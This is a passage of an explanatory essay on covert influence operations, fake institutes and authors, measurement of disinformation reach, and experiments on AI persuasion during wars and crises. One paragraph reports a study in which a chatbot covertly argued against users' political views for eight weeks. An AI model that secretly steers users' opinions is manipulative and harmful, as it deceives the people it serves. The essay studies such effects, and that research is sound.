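The Florida newspaper's publisher, David Adlerstein, said the Hoskins column came from a supplier he trusted. He relied on the supplier's judgement, the supplier presumably believed that Hoskins was real, and readers relied on the newspaper. Each could reasonably assume that someone else had checked. The column appeared under the newspaper's name at its real web address, so it would have passed the tests that catch a copied news site.

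Daily Kos had not really vouched for Hoskins either. His work appeared in its community section, which the site told NPR is separate from its staff's reporting. The site warns readers there that staff do not review posts before publication. Someone pitching his work to another editor could still truthfully say that Hoskins had appeared on Daily Kos. Middle East Monitor did not respond to NPR.

The operators' use of ChatGPT again exposed them, but Iran Journal reports that the name Michael Harrison had already surfaced in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The last article OpenAI identified is from October. An editor who searched for the name together with "Iran" after March might have found the connection, but hardly anyone would add "Iran" to the search unless they were already suspicious.

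OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but it could not identify the firm or a client. It does not say that the Iranian government ran the operation. An invented author does not prove a political motive. In 2025 Business Insider and Wired removed articles by a "Margaux Blanchard", who also seems to have been fictitious, and it remained unclear who was behind the name.

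Antoniuk reports that the articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets, while Brodsky and Сизов both say at least 20. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though that figure doesn't show how many people read the articles. OpenAI rated the articles in category four and the same group's batches of social media comments, which drew few likes or replies, in category two. This fits a pattern OpenAI sees in the 30 covert operations it has exposed over two and a half years, where those that get material into real media tend to reach further than those that depend on fake accounts.

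### Which cues failed

The four cases defeated the usual checks in different ways:

| What a reader might check | Burke Institute | Hanover Institute | Social Research Center | The seven authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people write the prose? | Yes, in most of the articles, but for other publishers | Disputed | Yes, for the most part | Unclear, and ChatGPT revised it |
| Is there a body of earlier work? | Yes, nearly all copied | 124 reports in nine days | More than 60 articles | Almost 100 articles |
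| Are the named people real? | Yes, but several had never agreed | It named nobody | The researchers were, the manager wasn't | No |
| Does the page name the sponsor? | No | Yes, in small print | No | No |

Fluent prose did not help readers judge the Burke Institute or the Social Research Center, and neither did human authorship, since people had written most of the articles at both.

The institutes' web addresses could not have revealed what they were, and neither could the fictional Institute for Strait Security's. In Hoskins's case, the address was misleading because it belonged to a real newspaper.

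A list of earlier publications used to be hard to fake because it took years to build and editors had to accept the work. The Burke Institute got its list by copying, and the seven authors got theirs by pitching to small outlets and posting where nobody reviews the text. Counting publications therefore reveals little. It is more useful to ask who approved them and whether anyone outside the institute has relied on the work.

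Named experts can still be good evidence if the reader confirms the affiliation through the experts rather than the institute. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of genuine affiliates mention an institute on their own university page, and that only 1% of people whose names it has borrowed do so. A page with no mention is then about five times (99 ÷ 20) as likely for a borrowed name as for a genuine affiliate. If three experts' pages all lack a mention, the ratio is about 120, provided that the omissions are independent. They may not be, since a new institute's genuine affiliates could all be slow to update their pages. Asking one of the experts by email would give better evidence.

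That check would have worked on the Burke Institute but failed on the Social Research Center, where the researchers really did work. The weak point there was Mia Clark. Real managers and freelancers leave traces, such as a former employer or colleagues who have met them. Neither a portrait nor a video by itself proves that a person is real. Brandt reports that the Burke campaign often used AI-generated profile photos and clips of people speaking to the camera. An acquaintance whom the reader finds independently is much harder to fake.

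For Hanover, the best check was to scroll to the bottom of the page.

### Hidden money at real think tanks

Hanover named its government sponsor in its notice, so the term "front institute" doesn't fit it well. Many genuine think tanks with decades of scholarship disclose less.

In 2025 the Quincy Institute, a donor-funded think tank that publishes Responsible Statecraft, examined 50 leading American think tanks. It judged that nine fully disclosed their funding, 23 partly disclosed it, and 18 disclosed nothing about their donors. American law allows this. Such charities report their large donors to the tax authorities, but the public version of the form omits the names.

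Partial disclosure can hide nearly as much as no disclosure. An institute may list its donors in broad bands, so readers can't tell whether a ministry supplied 2% or 20% of the budget. If a donor gives through an intermediary fund, only the fund's name appears. Most often, the institute lists a company as a donor in its annual report but doesn't mention the donation in a paper about that company's business. Readers who reach the paper through a link are unlikely to look for the annual report.

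Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) is more open. Brookings, a large American think tank, wrote it as part of a joint project with CEPS, a research institute in Brussels. The report states that Facebook, Google and Microsoft are donor members of CEPS. That matters because the report is about how far countries can do without foreign technology, which these companies sell. It also says that the views are entirely the authors' own. Readers can't verify that, but because they know about the donors, they can tell which passages to read with more care.

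Donors sometimes want more than research. In 2014 the New York Times reported that Norway's government had agreed to pay the Center for Global Development in Washington $5 million, in part to press American officials to double spending on a foreign aid programme. Executives at the think tanks in that investigation said that such arrangements did not compromise their work. One objection is that policymakers may not realise that a foreign government is paying for a seemingly independent scholar to speak to them. But research needs funding, and a government may fund a centre because its scholars already agree with it.

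An institute can be secretive about its backers without being controlled by them, or controlled without being secretive. Hanover was fairly open about its sponsor but had no apparent independence, since an agency created it for a client. A university centre with an anonymous donor may be independent despite the secrecy. The Social Research Center had both problems, although its staff seem to have done honest work on the topics they were given. Hidden backing is therefore a matter of degree, and one undisclosed donor is not enough to put a real institute in the same class as Burke.

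One way to judge whether an institute's main funder controls it is to look for work the funder would have disliked. A think tank that takes money from an arms manufacturer and has argued against one of its contracts has shown some independence. The absence of such work is weaker evidence, because the subject may never have come up. The test also depends on the institute having done its own research, since a site full of copied articles can easily contain a few that its sponsor would hate.

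## Estimating the effect on public belief

Finding out who was behind an article does not show whether it changed anyone's mind, and published figures on influence operations often don't measure that either. Exposure means that a person had the chance to see an article, and researchers count it in clicks, views or followers. Belief means accepting the claim just after reading it. A lasting opinion is one the person still holds weeks or months later, and behaviour is what they then do, such as voting, giving money or leaving a city. A click does not show that someone believed an article, and an opinion that changes during a ten-minute experiment may change back within days.

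SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous way to assess digital influence is to measure a change in behaviour against a counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened without the operation. This comparison matters because operations often push views that are spreading anyway. In 2022 the Doppelganger copies ran false articles claiming to Germans that sanctions would leave them short of gas. Gas prices had already soared, so opposition to sanctions could have risen that winter without those articles.

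### The Breakout Scale

It is hard to observe what people would have believed without an operation, so investigators usually rate how far it spread. The most common tool is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020. *The Breakout Scale* bases the rating on evidence that other people can check and that is available as soon as a post appears.

Suppose an operation invents a report that a navy has mined a harbour. If the report circulates only within one community of like-minded people on Telegram, the operation is in Category One. It moves to Category Two if other communities on Telegram pick up the report, or if the same community also posts it on X. It is in Category Three when the report has spread to several communities on several platforms. It reaches Category Four when mainstream media repeat the report, and Category Five when a celebrity, a political candidate or someone similarly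 prominent does. Category Six requires a policy response or some other concrete action, such as a government closing the harbour. An operation that calls for violence goes straight into Category Six.

OpenAI's ratings from 2026 cover most of the scale:

| Category | How far the operation spread | Example rated by OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", from China |
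| Two | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | Comments by the Iranian group behind the seven invented authors |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| Four | Mainstream media | Articles by the seven invented authors |
| Five | Prominent individuals | Dark Clark, the first at this level |
| Six | A policy response or other action, or a call for violence | None up to October |

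The "Tech and Tariffs" accounts posted false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI, which was assessing claims made against itself, found that most of the posts drew little or no engagement and that the claims didn't spread beyond X. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found that related Chinese activity against American data centres didn't reach a meaningful wider audience either. OpenAI thought the Burke Institute's audience mattered less than the false authority it had built up and could have used later.

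Dark Clark fits the definition of Category Five because a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to its hoax about Ukrainian nationalism in Peruvian schools. Disinfo Digest's *„Dark Clark”. Piskorski, Braun i rosyjska prowokacja* (2026) describes how the story reached Poland. On 2 July, Mateusz Piskorski wrote in the periodical Myśl Polska about an event at the Romeo Luna Victoria school in Lima. According to Peruvian press reports, pupils there had learned about the nationalists Stepan Bandera and Symon Petliura, and about Volodymyr Zelensky. Piskorski accused Ukrainian diplomats of promoting a nationalist view of history. A Polish reader who checked would have found a real school and real press reports, because the deception was about who had asked for the event. A writer could therefore have repeated the story in good faith.

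Brookings, which published the scale, says that it lets analysts gauge impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. It therefore can't show that a Category Five operation persuaded more people than a Category Three one. One politician's remark to a small audience is enough for Category Five, while a false story that ten million people see on social media stays in Category Three if no newspaper or prominent person repeats it. The top of the scale is ambiguous. Some Peruvian schools apparently held the events, which is a concrete action, but because of a forged email and not because a story had spread.

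Ratings can also rest on false evidence. In 2024 OpenAI put a Russian operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have "information partnerships" with other organisations. OpenAI revisited that rating in 2025 after concluding that the partnerships were probably fictional.

Some operations don't want a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but has proved limited for others. The Hanover Institute, which apparently wrote for chatbots, is an example of the latter.

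OpenAI observed that operations reach further when they get into real media. If reach means a higher category on the Breakout Scale, this is partly true by definition, because an operation normally enters Category Four by getting into the media. Huo reports that such operations also appeared to have reached wider audiences, which would be better evidence.

### How many people visited the false sites

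The best audience data for copied news sites come from Bavaria's intelligence service, which published records from two servers that Doppelganger used. EU DisinfoLab reports 828,842 clicks in 7,983 campaigns between May 2023 and July 2024, or about 100 clicks per campaign. The real Der Spiegel gets more visits than that total on an ordinary day. Germany and France had about 250,000 clicks each, the United States 181,000 and Ukraine 149,000.

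Those four countries account for nearly all of the total, so the total seems to leave out clicks in Israel, Poland and Italy, where the operators ran more than 400 campaigns. The records also miss the first year of the operation and any servers that the service didn't find. But researchers, automated programs and people who opened several links must have inflated the count somewhat. The figures measure only exposure, and they don't show how many visitors noticed the fake or how many people saw a headline on Facebook without clicking.

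DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives a much larger estimate, that a typical wave of Doppelganger stories exposes 1.5 to 2.7 million people. Most of them (1.2 to 2.4 million) subscribe to big pro-Kremlin Telegram channels such as Readovka and SolovievLive. DomainTools allowed for people who follow several channels, but a subscriber may not open a given post. Subscribers have also chosen pro-Kremlin news, and many are presumably Russian. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how many undecided Germans or Americans saw a story.

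Invented news outlets often have tiny audiences. Newstop Africa, a brand of the Stop News operation, had 172 followers on X in August 2025, and none of the posts that OpenAI found had more than four retweets. Its AI newsreader's 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared them or that the media had cited them. The Citizen Lab found negligible traffic at the 123 Chinese-run sites that posed as local news outlets.

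The reported figures for Storm-1516, the Russian operation that plants stories on invented sites and spreads them on X, are much higher. NewsGuard reported in April 2025 that five of the operation's false claims about France had drawn 55.8 million views in 38,877 posts. But X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, even if they scroll past it, whereas clicking a Doppelganger link took at least some interest. One person can also account for many views.

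### What the operators told their funders

The Social Design Agency, one of the two Russian companies behind Doppelganger, had to convince its funders that the campaign worked. EU DisinfoLab describes leaked working documents, obtained by the Washington Post, in which the operators reported weekly on performance and tracked engagement on Facebook, YouTube, Telegram and TikTok. According to another leak, described in VSquare's *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (2024), the agency's bots posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024.

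That comes to about 280,000 comments a day, but this is a count of what the agency produced and would have been the same if nobody had read the comments. The Bavarian records for the same months show links with about 100 clicks per campaign.

The agency also treated attention from its opponents as success. Thomas Rid, who studied the leaked files, argues in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024) that anxious coverage in the West gave the campaign its biggest boost. EU DisinfoLab, which first exposed Doppelganger, recommends his article and advises caution about the campaign's impact. Journalists can still report on such operations, since exposure also helps readers and platforms, but they shouldn't repeat an operator's own figures as a measure of influence. The Dark Clark operators likewise exaggerated in their reports to their superior.

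### Experiments with propaganda articles

Experiments can measure belief directly, because researchers decide at random who reads an article. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, used six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. One article claimed that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3 write new versions of each article from a sentence or two giving its main point, with unrelated propaganda as a model of style. In December 2021, 8,221 Americans took part.

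Among participants who had not read about an article's main claim, 24.4% agreed with it, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 version. When a person improved the prompts or removed the weakest texts, the AI versions were at least as persuasive as the originals.

These are large effects, but the experiment measured belief immediately after people had read an article that they were paid to read. Several of the claims were also obscure, such as one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the wall on the Mexican border. Readers with no earlier opinion on a claim may accept whatever they have just read. Current models write far better than GPT-3. Still, human propagandists were already slightly more persuasive than GPT-3, so it mainly offered them a lower cost of producing text rather than greater persuasiveness.

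A second test comes from DC Weekly, a real propaganda site that published the false story about Zelensky's yachts. In September 2023, it began using OpenAI's models to rewrite other outlets' articles. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In the same study, 880 Americans were shown articles from before and after the change, and they found the later ones about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. This study also involved an early model and measured immediate reactions. It shows that the site could expand without becoming less convincing to those who read it, but not that it gained more readers.

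### Experiments with chatbots

Newer research mostly studies conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something that wasn't political. These are the average shifts compared with that group:

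| Who argued for the policy | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

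Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard a higher share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This suggests that readers may not notice factual errors in commentary on an unfamiliar war.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

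These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about a seventh of the change in opinion lasted. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. When donors got a new chance to give after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

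Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to covert influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. The covert chatbot probably had less effect, despite hiding its motive, because users got less argument from it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with spreadsheets may rarely bring up economic policy.

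### Why a chatbot's success doesn't carry over to an article

A chatbot can respond to a reader's particular doubt, while the writer of an article has to guess at it. The AI in the debating experiments also wrote more than twice as much as a typical op-ed, some 1,900 words in an average conversation (about six and a half exchanges at 294 words a message). The participants had agreed to a discussion and stayed for about 14 minutes, whereas someone who opens a link to a copied newspaper can leave after the headline.

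The subject is different too. Participants could judge an argument about British policy partly on its merits, but readers of a report on troop movements have to rely largely on trust in its source, and a copied news site imitates a source they trust. A good copy might therefore persuade people of a false claim when a chatbot could not. A fake institute's argument about sanctions is closer to the policy debates, and labelling such an argument as AI-written seems to make little difference to its effect.

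The propaganda articles raised agreement by 19 to 23 percentage points, while the AI in conversation moved opinion by 13 points. These figures cannot be compared directly, so they do not show whether articles are weaker. The first is a change in the share of people who agreed with a mostly obscure claim, and the second is an average movement on a scale about a policy that people may have known well. No experiment of this kind measures how many people would have read the article if nobody had paid them to.

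### Belief during actual wars

Surveys taken during a crisis could fill some of that gap, but they are hard to interpret. After the 2016 American election, Allcott and Gentzkow asked about 1,200 people whether they remembered false headlines from the campaign. *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (2017) reports that about 15% recalled seeing a typical one, and about 8% recalled seeing it and said they had believed it. The survey also included false headlines the researchers had invented. Nearly as many people said they remembered those, and about 8% said they had believed them. Without this comparison, the researchers would have greatly overestimated the reach of the headlines that had actually circulated.

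In May 2025 India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days, and false reports spread on both sides. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, analysed 437 misleading posts on X in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025). Verified accounts posted 179 of them, and only 73 carried a correction from X's users. A faked video in which a Pakistani general admitted losing two jets got about 700,000 views. These counts of posts and views don't measure how many Indians or Pakistanis believed the video, or for how long.

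In a Gallup Pakistan poll after the ceasefire, 96% of respondents said that Pakistan had won. That figure doesn't measure how well disinformation worked, because "Who won?" has no agreed answer and people's answers could have come from the government, television, their families or national pride. Some of the most dramatic false reports also came from established broadcasters. Several Indian television channels reported an attack on Karachi's port that never happened, and checking a channel's name or web address would only have confirmed that the report came from that channel.

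For planted commentary on the 2026 war with Iran, the evidence again consists of counts, such as OpenAI's count of articles under the seven invented names. These counts don't show whether readers accepted the articles' arguments about the war. To measure that, a survey would have to ask people about a specific claim from one of the articles and where they had come across it, and include a similar claim that nobody had published for comparison.

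Even a survey about specific claims doesn't show why people believe them. In 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,000 Americans for NewsGuard about a set of false claims. About a third believed at least one of three that Russian propaganda had spread, mostly about Ukraine. Many Americans had heard similar things from politicians at home, and the poll can't separate Russia's contribution from that of other sources.

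### The case that the effect is small

In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. In their view, demand limits misinformation. There was already far more false content than most people ever looked at, so making it easier to produce more should change little.

The best evidence from a real operation comes from *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The researchers matched surveys of almost 1,500 American Twitter users with the posts that could have appeared in their feeds during the 2016 election campaign. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. 1% of the users, mostly strong Republicans, accounted for 70% of the exposures,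 and everybody saw far more posts from ordinary news media and politicians. The study covers one platform and one election, and it could have missed a very small effect, but it examines exposure to a real operation, unlike the laboratory experiments.

Although Hackenburg and colleagues found AI very persuasive, they make a similar point. Online, the number of people who see a message varies far more than its persuasiveness does, so exposure can matter more.

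A rough estimate for Doppelganger in Germany assumes that each of the 250,000 recorded clicks came from a different voter and that the articles persuaded 19 in every 100 readers, as the GPT-3 propaganda did. About 48,000 people would then have changed their minds, or 0.08% of an electorate of some 60 million. If only a seventh of that effect lasted, as in the chatbot experiments, about 7,000 would still believe the claim months later. The assumptions about clicks and persuasion are generous, but the count excludes clicks on the missing servers. Even ten times as many clicks would have persuaded fewer than 1% of voters at first.

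### The case that it may be larger

That calculation treats every story as a separate event. DomainTools thinks this misses the purpose of the campaign, which it says is "narrative saturation", or repeating an idea so often that it begins to seem normal. *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018) offers some support, finding that seeing a false headline even once made people rate it as more accurate later. The effect was small and did not occur for completely implausible statements.

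But repetition only works on people who see the messages repeatedly. The Telegram subscribers in DomainTools' estimate probably do, but most of them already believe most of what the messages claim. For other audiences, the concentrated exposure on Twitter suggests that a few heavy users see many of the messages, while most people see almost none. Saturation is plausibly what the operators want, but DomainTools counts potential audiences and doesn't measure whether beliefs changed, so its estimate isn't evidence that they succeed.

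A stronger reason to expect larger effects is that some stories get into real media. People who would never click on a strange link may read the same claim in their usual newspaper, with no sign of where it came from. Counting clicks on the first site then misses most of the audience. The yacht story first appeared in a video on an obscure YouTube channel. DC Weekly, which few Americans had heard of, then picked it up, and some American politicians later repeated it. According to Antoniuk, some of Dark Clark's forged material spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. AI can help stories get into real media. According to Bot Mutiny, Darren Linvill, a disinformation researcher at Clemson University and a co-author of the DC Weekly study, told NPR that AI had made the Iranian articles read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

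Influence operations do get stories into news outlets, but rarely. Most of the operations in OpenAI's reports never did, and a story in a small outlet may still have few readers. An average across the whole campaign would be misleading, since one success could matter more than thousands of links that nobody opened. Small reach on social media is also poor evidence of a small effect if the operation was trying to reach editors.

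Fakes may also make people doubt everything without believing any particular fake. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed 2,005 British people versions of a video in which AI made Barack Obama appear to say things he never said. The deceptive versions left more people uncertain than deceived. Those who were uncertain also trusted news on social media less. Some of that distrust may be healthy, given how much false material circulates there. It becomes harmful when people distrust honest reports just as much, and surveys that measure only belief in false claims would miss that harm.

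### True reports dismissed as fake

General doubt helps anyone who wants to avoid the consequences of a true report. The lawyers Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend." The more people know about convincing fakes, the easier it is to dismiss something genuine as fake.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians gain support by calling true stories misinformation, using five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician and then read the politician's response. Calling the story misinformation won more support than saying nothing or apologising, whether the politician stressed how hard it was to know what was true or rallied supporters against political opponents. This worked when participants had read about the scandal, but made no clear difference when they had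 seen a video.

The experiments took place before AI could easily make realistic video. People have since learned that it can, so a politician may now find it easier to deny a recording. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump said that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of Kamala Harris's rally at Detroit's airport, although thousands of people had attended and reporters had filmed it. In September 2025 he called a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window probably AI-generated, although his own press office had indicated that it was real. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

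Governments at war dismissed real evidence as fake before they could blame AI. In April 2022, when journalists photographed dead civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, Russia's defence ministry called the images staged. Satellite pictures showed bodies lying in the same street while Russian troops still held the town. Someone used to fakes could have found the photographs and the ministry's statement equally doubtful, but the satellite pictures gave them a way to tell which was true.

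## When officials, editors and markets act on a false source

Most people who believe a false report about a war can do little about it, but a defence minister can answer it with a threat, an editor can pass it on to millions of readers, and traders can move prices before anyone has checked it. These people also have staff, contacts and experience that ordinary readers lack and that could help them work out where a report came from, but the documented failures show that they don't always use these advantages.

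### Officials who believed a false report

On 20 December 2016, the website AWD News published a story claiming that Israel's defence minister had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria, according to Scroll.in's *Fake news story about Israel threatening Pakistan with nuclear attack irks Islamabad*. Three days later, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too". Israel's defence ministry replied the next day that the story was "entirely false", according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*. Asif deleted the tweet and the exchange did not escalate, but NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, points out that the same mistake could happen during a diplomatic crisis.

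The Pakistani newspaper Dawn noticed that the story contradicted itself. The headline attributed the threat to the "Israeli Defense Minister", but the first paragraph attributed it to Moshe Ya'alon, who no longer held that job. Asif could have noticed this just by reading the story. He couldn't easily have phoned his Israeli counterpart, since the two countries have no diplomatic relations, but a former Pakistani ambassador said that he should at least have consulted the foreign ministry. No language model in 2016 could write a coherent news story, so AI had no part in this. An analyst at the security company FireEye later linked AWD News to an Iranian influence operation, according to The Express Tribune's *Iranian fake news website provoked Khawaja Asif to threaten Israel*. That link doesn't show that the operators hoped a minister would respond.

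Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, trusted a fake newspaper front page. From 10 May 2025, the day of the ceasefire between India and Pakistan, social media users shared a picture of what looked like the Daily Telegraph's front page, with a headline calling Pakistan's air force "The Undisputed King of the Skies". Dar told the Senate that the British paper had written this, Deccan Herald reports. Das (2025) established in *Pakistan's Deputy PM Quotes Fake Article To Hail PAF* that the Telegraph had published no such article. Full Fact had reached the same conclusion about the page on 15 May, in *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* (2025). Full Fact thought AI might have made the picture, although ordinary image-editing software would have been enough. Dar was boasting about fighting that had already ended, so the mistake was more embarrassing than dangerous.

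In the third case, an official asked before acting publicly. A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso used AI to make a video in which journalists seemed to report that a colonel had seized power in France. He posted it on TikTok on 9 December 2025 and then on Facebook. It drew more than 12 million views, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025). President Emmanuel Macron later said that an African leader, whom he didn't name, had sent him a Facebook message asking "What's happening in your country?" heise online's *Fake news about coup* dates the message to a Sunday, presumably 14 December, five days after the video appeared.

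The story rests on Macron's word. LBC reports that he told it while complaining that Facebook had refused to remove the video, so he had a reason to make it sound dangerous. If the story is accurate, the video worried the leader, but he checked it with the person best placed to know. Anyone who suspected a foreign government would have been wrong, since the teenager reportedly just wanted to show off his technical skills.

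### The invented Iranian quotation

The best-documented case from the 2026 war with Iran is an invented statement attributed to an Iranian commander. On the morning of 5 August, an anonymous X account in India posted that Ahmad Vahidi, who commands Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had vowed to keep pursuing nuclear weapons as long as Israel and the United States had them. Three New York Times reporters, Myers, Bergman and Fassihi, found no evidence that Vahidi had said this, according to an excerpt republished by the Carnegie Endowment.

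Readers had several reasons to doubt the original post. It had spelling and grammar mistakes and a cartoonish AI-generated mushroom cloud, according to the Chinese news site ifeng, which retold the Times report. Fact-checkers had already criticised the account that posted it, which had 175,000 followers, for spreading false claims. Two hours later, a second Indian account posted the quotation in Hindi. An Israeli fact-checking group found that this second account had published another invented Vahidi quotation a week earlier.

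The claim then moved to sources with more authority. An X account called Mossad Commentary repeated it, though Stephen N R notes in *From India to Israel to US* that the account has no known connection to the Israeli intelligence agency it is named after. About half an hour later, the English-language account of Channel 14, an Israeli television station, posted the quotation without giving a source. It presented the quotation as Iran's first open admission that it was building a bomb, although the station's Hebrew newsroom had not reported it.

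Within about three hours, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told an audience in Jerusalem that Vahidi had declared this intention, introducing the claim with "We heard today". He named no source, so listeners could easily have assumed it came from Israeli intelligence. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the United Nations, then shared the claim with the comment "Finally admitting what has been obvious for years". Senator Rick Scott quoted Channel 14's report as fact, and Fox News discussed the quotation on air. Some posts in India now cited "Israeli media" as confirmation of a claim that had started in India.

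The first correction came within hours of the speech, when Ynet's *Did Iran’s IRGC chief really vow to develop nuclear weapons?* (2026) reported that no Iranian outlet had carried the statement attributed to Vahidi. It also pointed out that Iran has denied for years that it wants a bomb, so a reversal by one of its top commanders would have been major news everywhere. Four days later, Ynet's *How a fake Iranian nuclear quote reached Netanyahu, Fox News* (2026) reported that a longer search had found no speech, video or transcript containing the remark, and no independent report of it by Reuters, AP or AFP. By then Waltz had deleted his post. Fox News later told viewers that the quotation was "unverified and inaccurate".

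It isn't clear that the quotation changed any policy. Netanyahu had been warning about an Iranian bomb for years and would probably have given nearly the same speech without the quotation. Nobody knows who invented it. Three days before it spread, Donald Trump had halted attacks on Iran to give peace talks a chance, and the disinformation researcher Darren Linvill thinks somebody wrote the quotation to wreck those talks. The timing fits that explanation, but the similar quotation from the second Indian account apparently came before the halt. Whoever runs an account that regularly invents quotations may simply have wanted attention.

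### A false headline and the stock market

American share prices were falling on 7 April 2025, days after Trump announced high tariffs on imports. That morning an X account called Walter Bloomberg posted that Trump was considering a 90-day pause in tariffs for every country except China, citing the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett. The post misrepresented an interview Hassett had given Fox News, according to TheWrap's *Reuters Retracts Bogus Report That Trump Was Considering Tariffs Pause*.

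The account is anonymous and has no connection to the financial news company Bloomberg. The Journal explains that it had long copied headlines as they appeared on Bloomberg's paid terminals, and that many people considered it reliable. Its 850,000 followers probably trusted it mainly for this record of accurate posts rather than for its name, and a record is normally a much better cue.

Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* gives the timeline. At about 10:15 an anchor on the business channel CNBC read the headline aloud and said the channel would try to find its source. By 10:18 an employee had put the report in an on-screen banner, wrongly believing that colleagues had confirmed it. Reuters published it at 10:20, citing CNBC. The White House denied it, and CNBC corrected itself on air within about 20 minutes of its first report, according to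 PolitiFact. Reuters withdrew its story.

American shares gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, Michigan Public (2025) reports. Fortune (2025) puts the rise in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at over 7%, nearly all of which disappeared after the denial. Reuters had published nothing when the $2.4 trillion rise ended, so most of the buyers had not waited for a news agency. CNBC said it had aired the banner while chasing the market's moves. The jump in prices may have made the rumour look true, even though the rumour was causing at least part of the jump.

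Professional traders may have had good reasons to buy before checking. Suppose, with invented figures, that an account is right 19 times out of 20, and that a trader who buys at once gains 2% when it is right and loses 3% when it is wrong. Her average gain is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 3, or 1.75%. If she waits ten minutes to check, the price will already have risen and she will gain almost nothing. Markets can therefore react to false reports even when every trader knows that some reports are false. By contrast, a minister deciding whether to threaten a nuclear power gains very little by acting ten minutes sooner and could lose a great deal if the report is wrong.

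There is no sign that AI wrote the post. Its content was not far-fetched either, because two days later Trump announced a 90-day pause that excluded China. A trader judging the report only by its plausibility would have had some reason to believe it, although Hassett had not said it.

Markets can also learn to discount a source. Davis and Geman (2026), in *Why oil markets are ignoring Trump's "truths"*, compared the average price of Brent crude oil in the five minutes before and after each of Trump's posts about the Iran war, and found that the changes had been shrinking. The posts are authentic, so traders seem to be judging what his statements are worth. But the posts may have contained less news as the war went on. If traders have become too sceptical, they will react too slowly to a post that matters.

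### Photographs from trusted agencies

In early March 2026 the Dutch news agency ANP removed about 1,000 pictures of Iran from its database because it suspected that AI had altered or created some of them. According to *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026), an Iranian agency called SalamPix had supplied the pictures to Abaca Press in France, which passed them to other agencies that sold them to the media. The Dutch broadcaster RTL had used three that it got through ANP, and Der Spiegel had used one. Deutsche Welle, where Baig and Kietzmann work, also found SalamPix pictures in its own articles.

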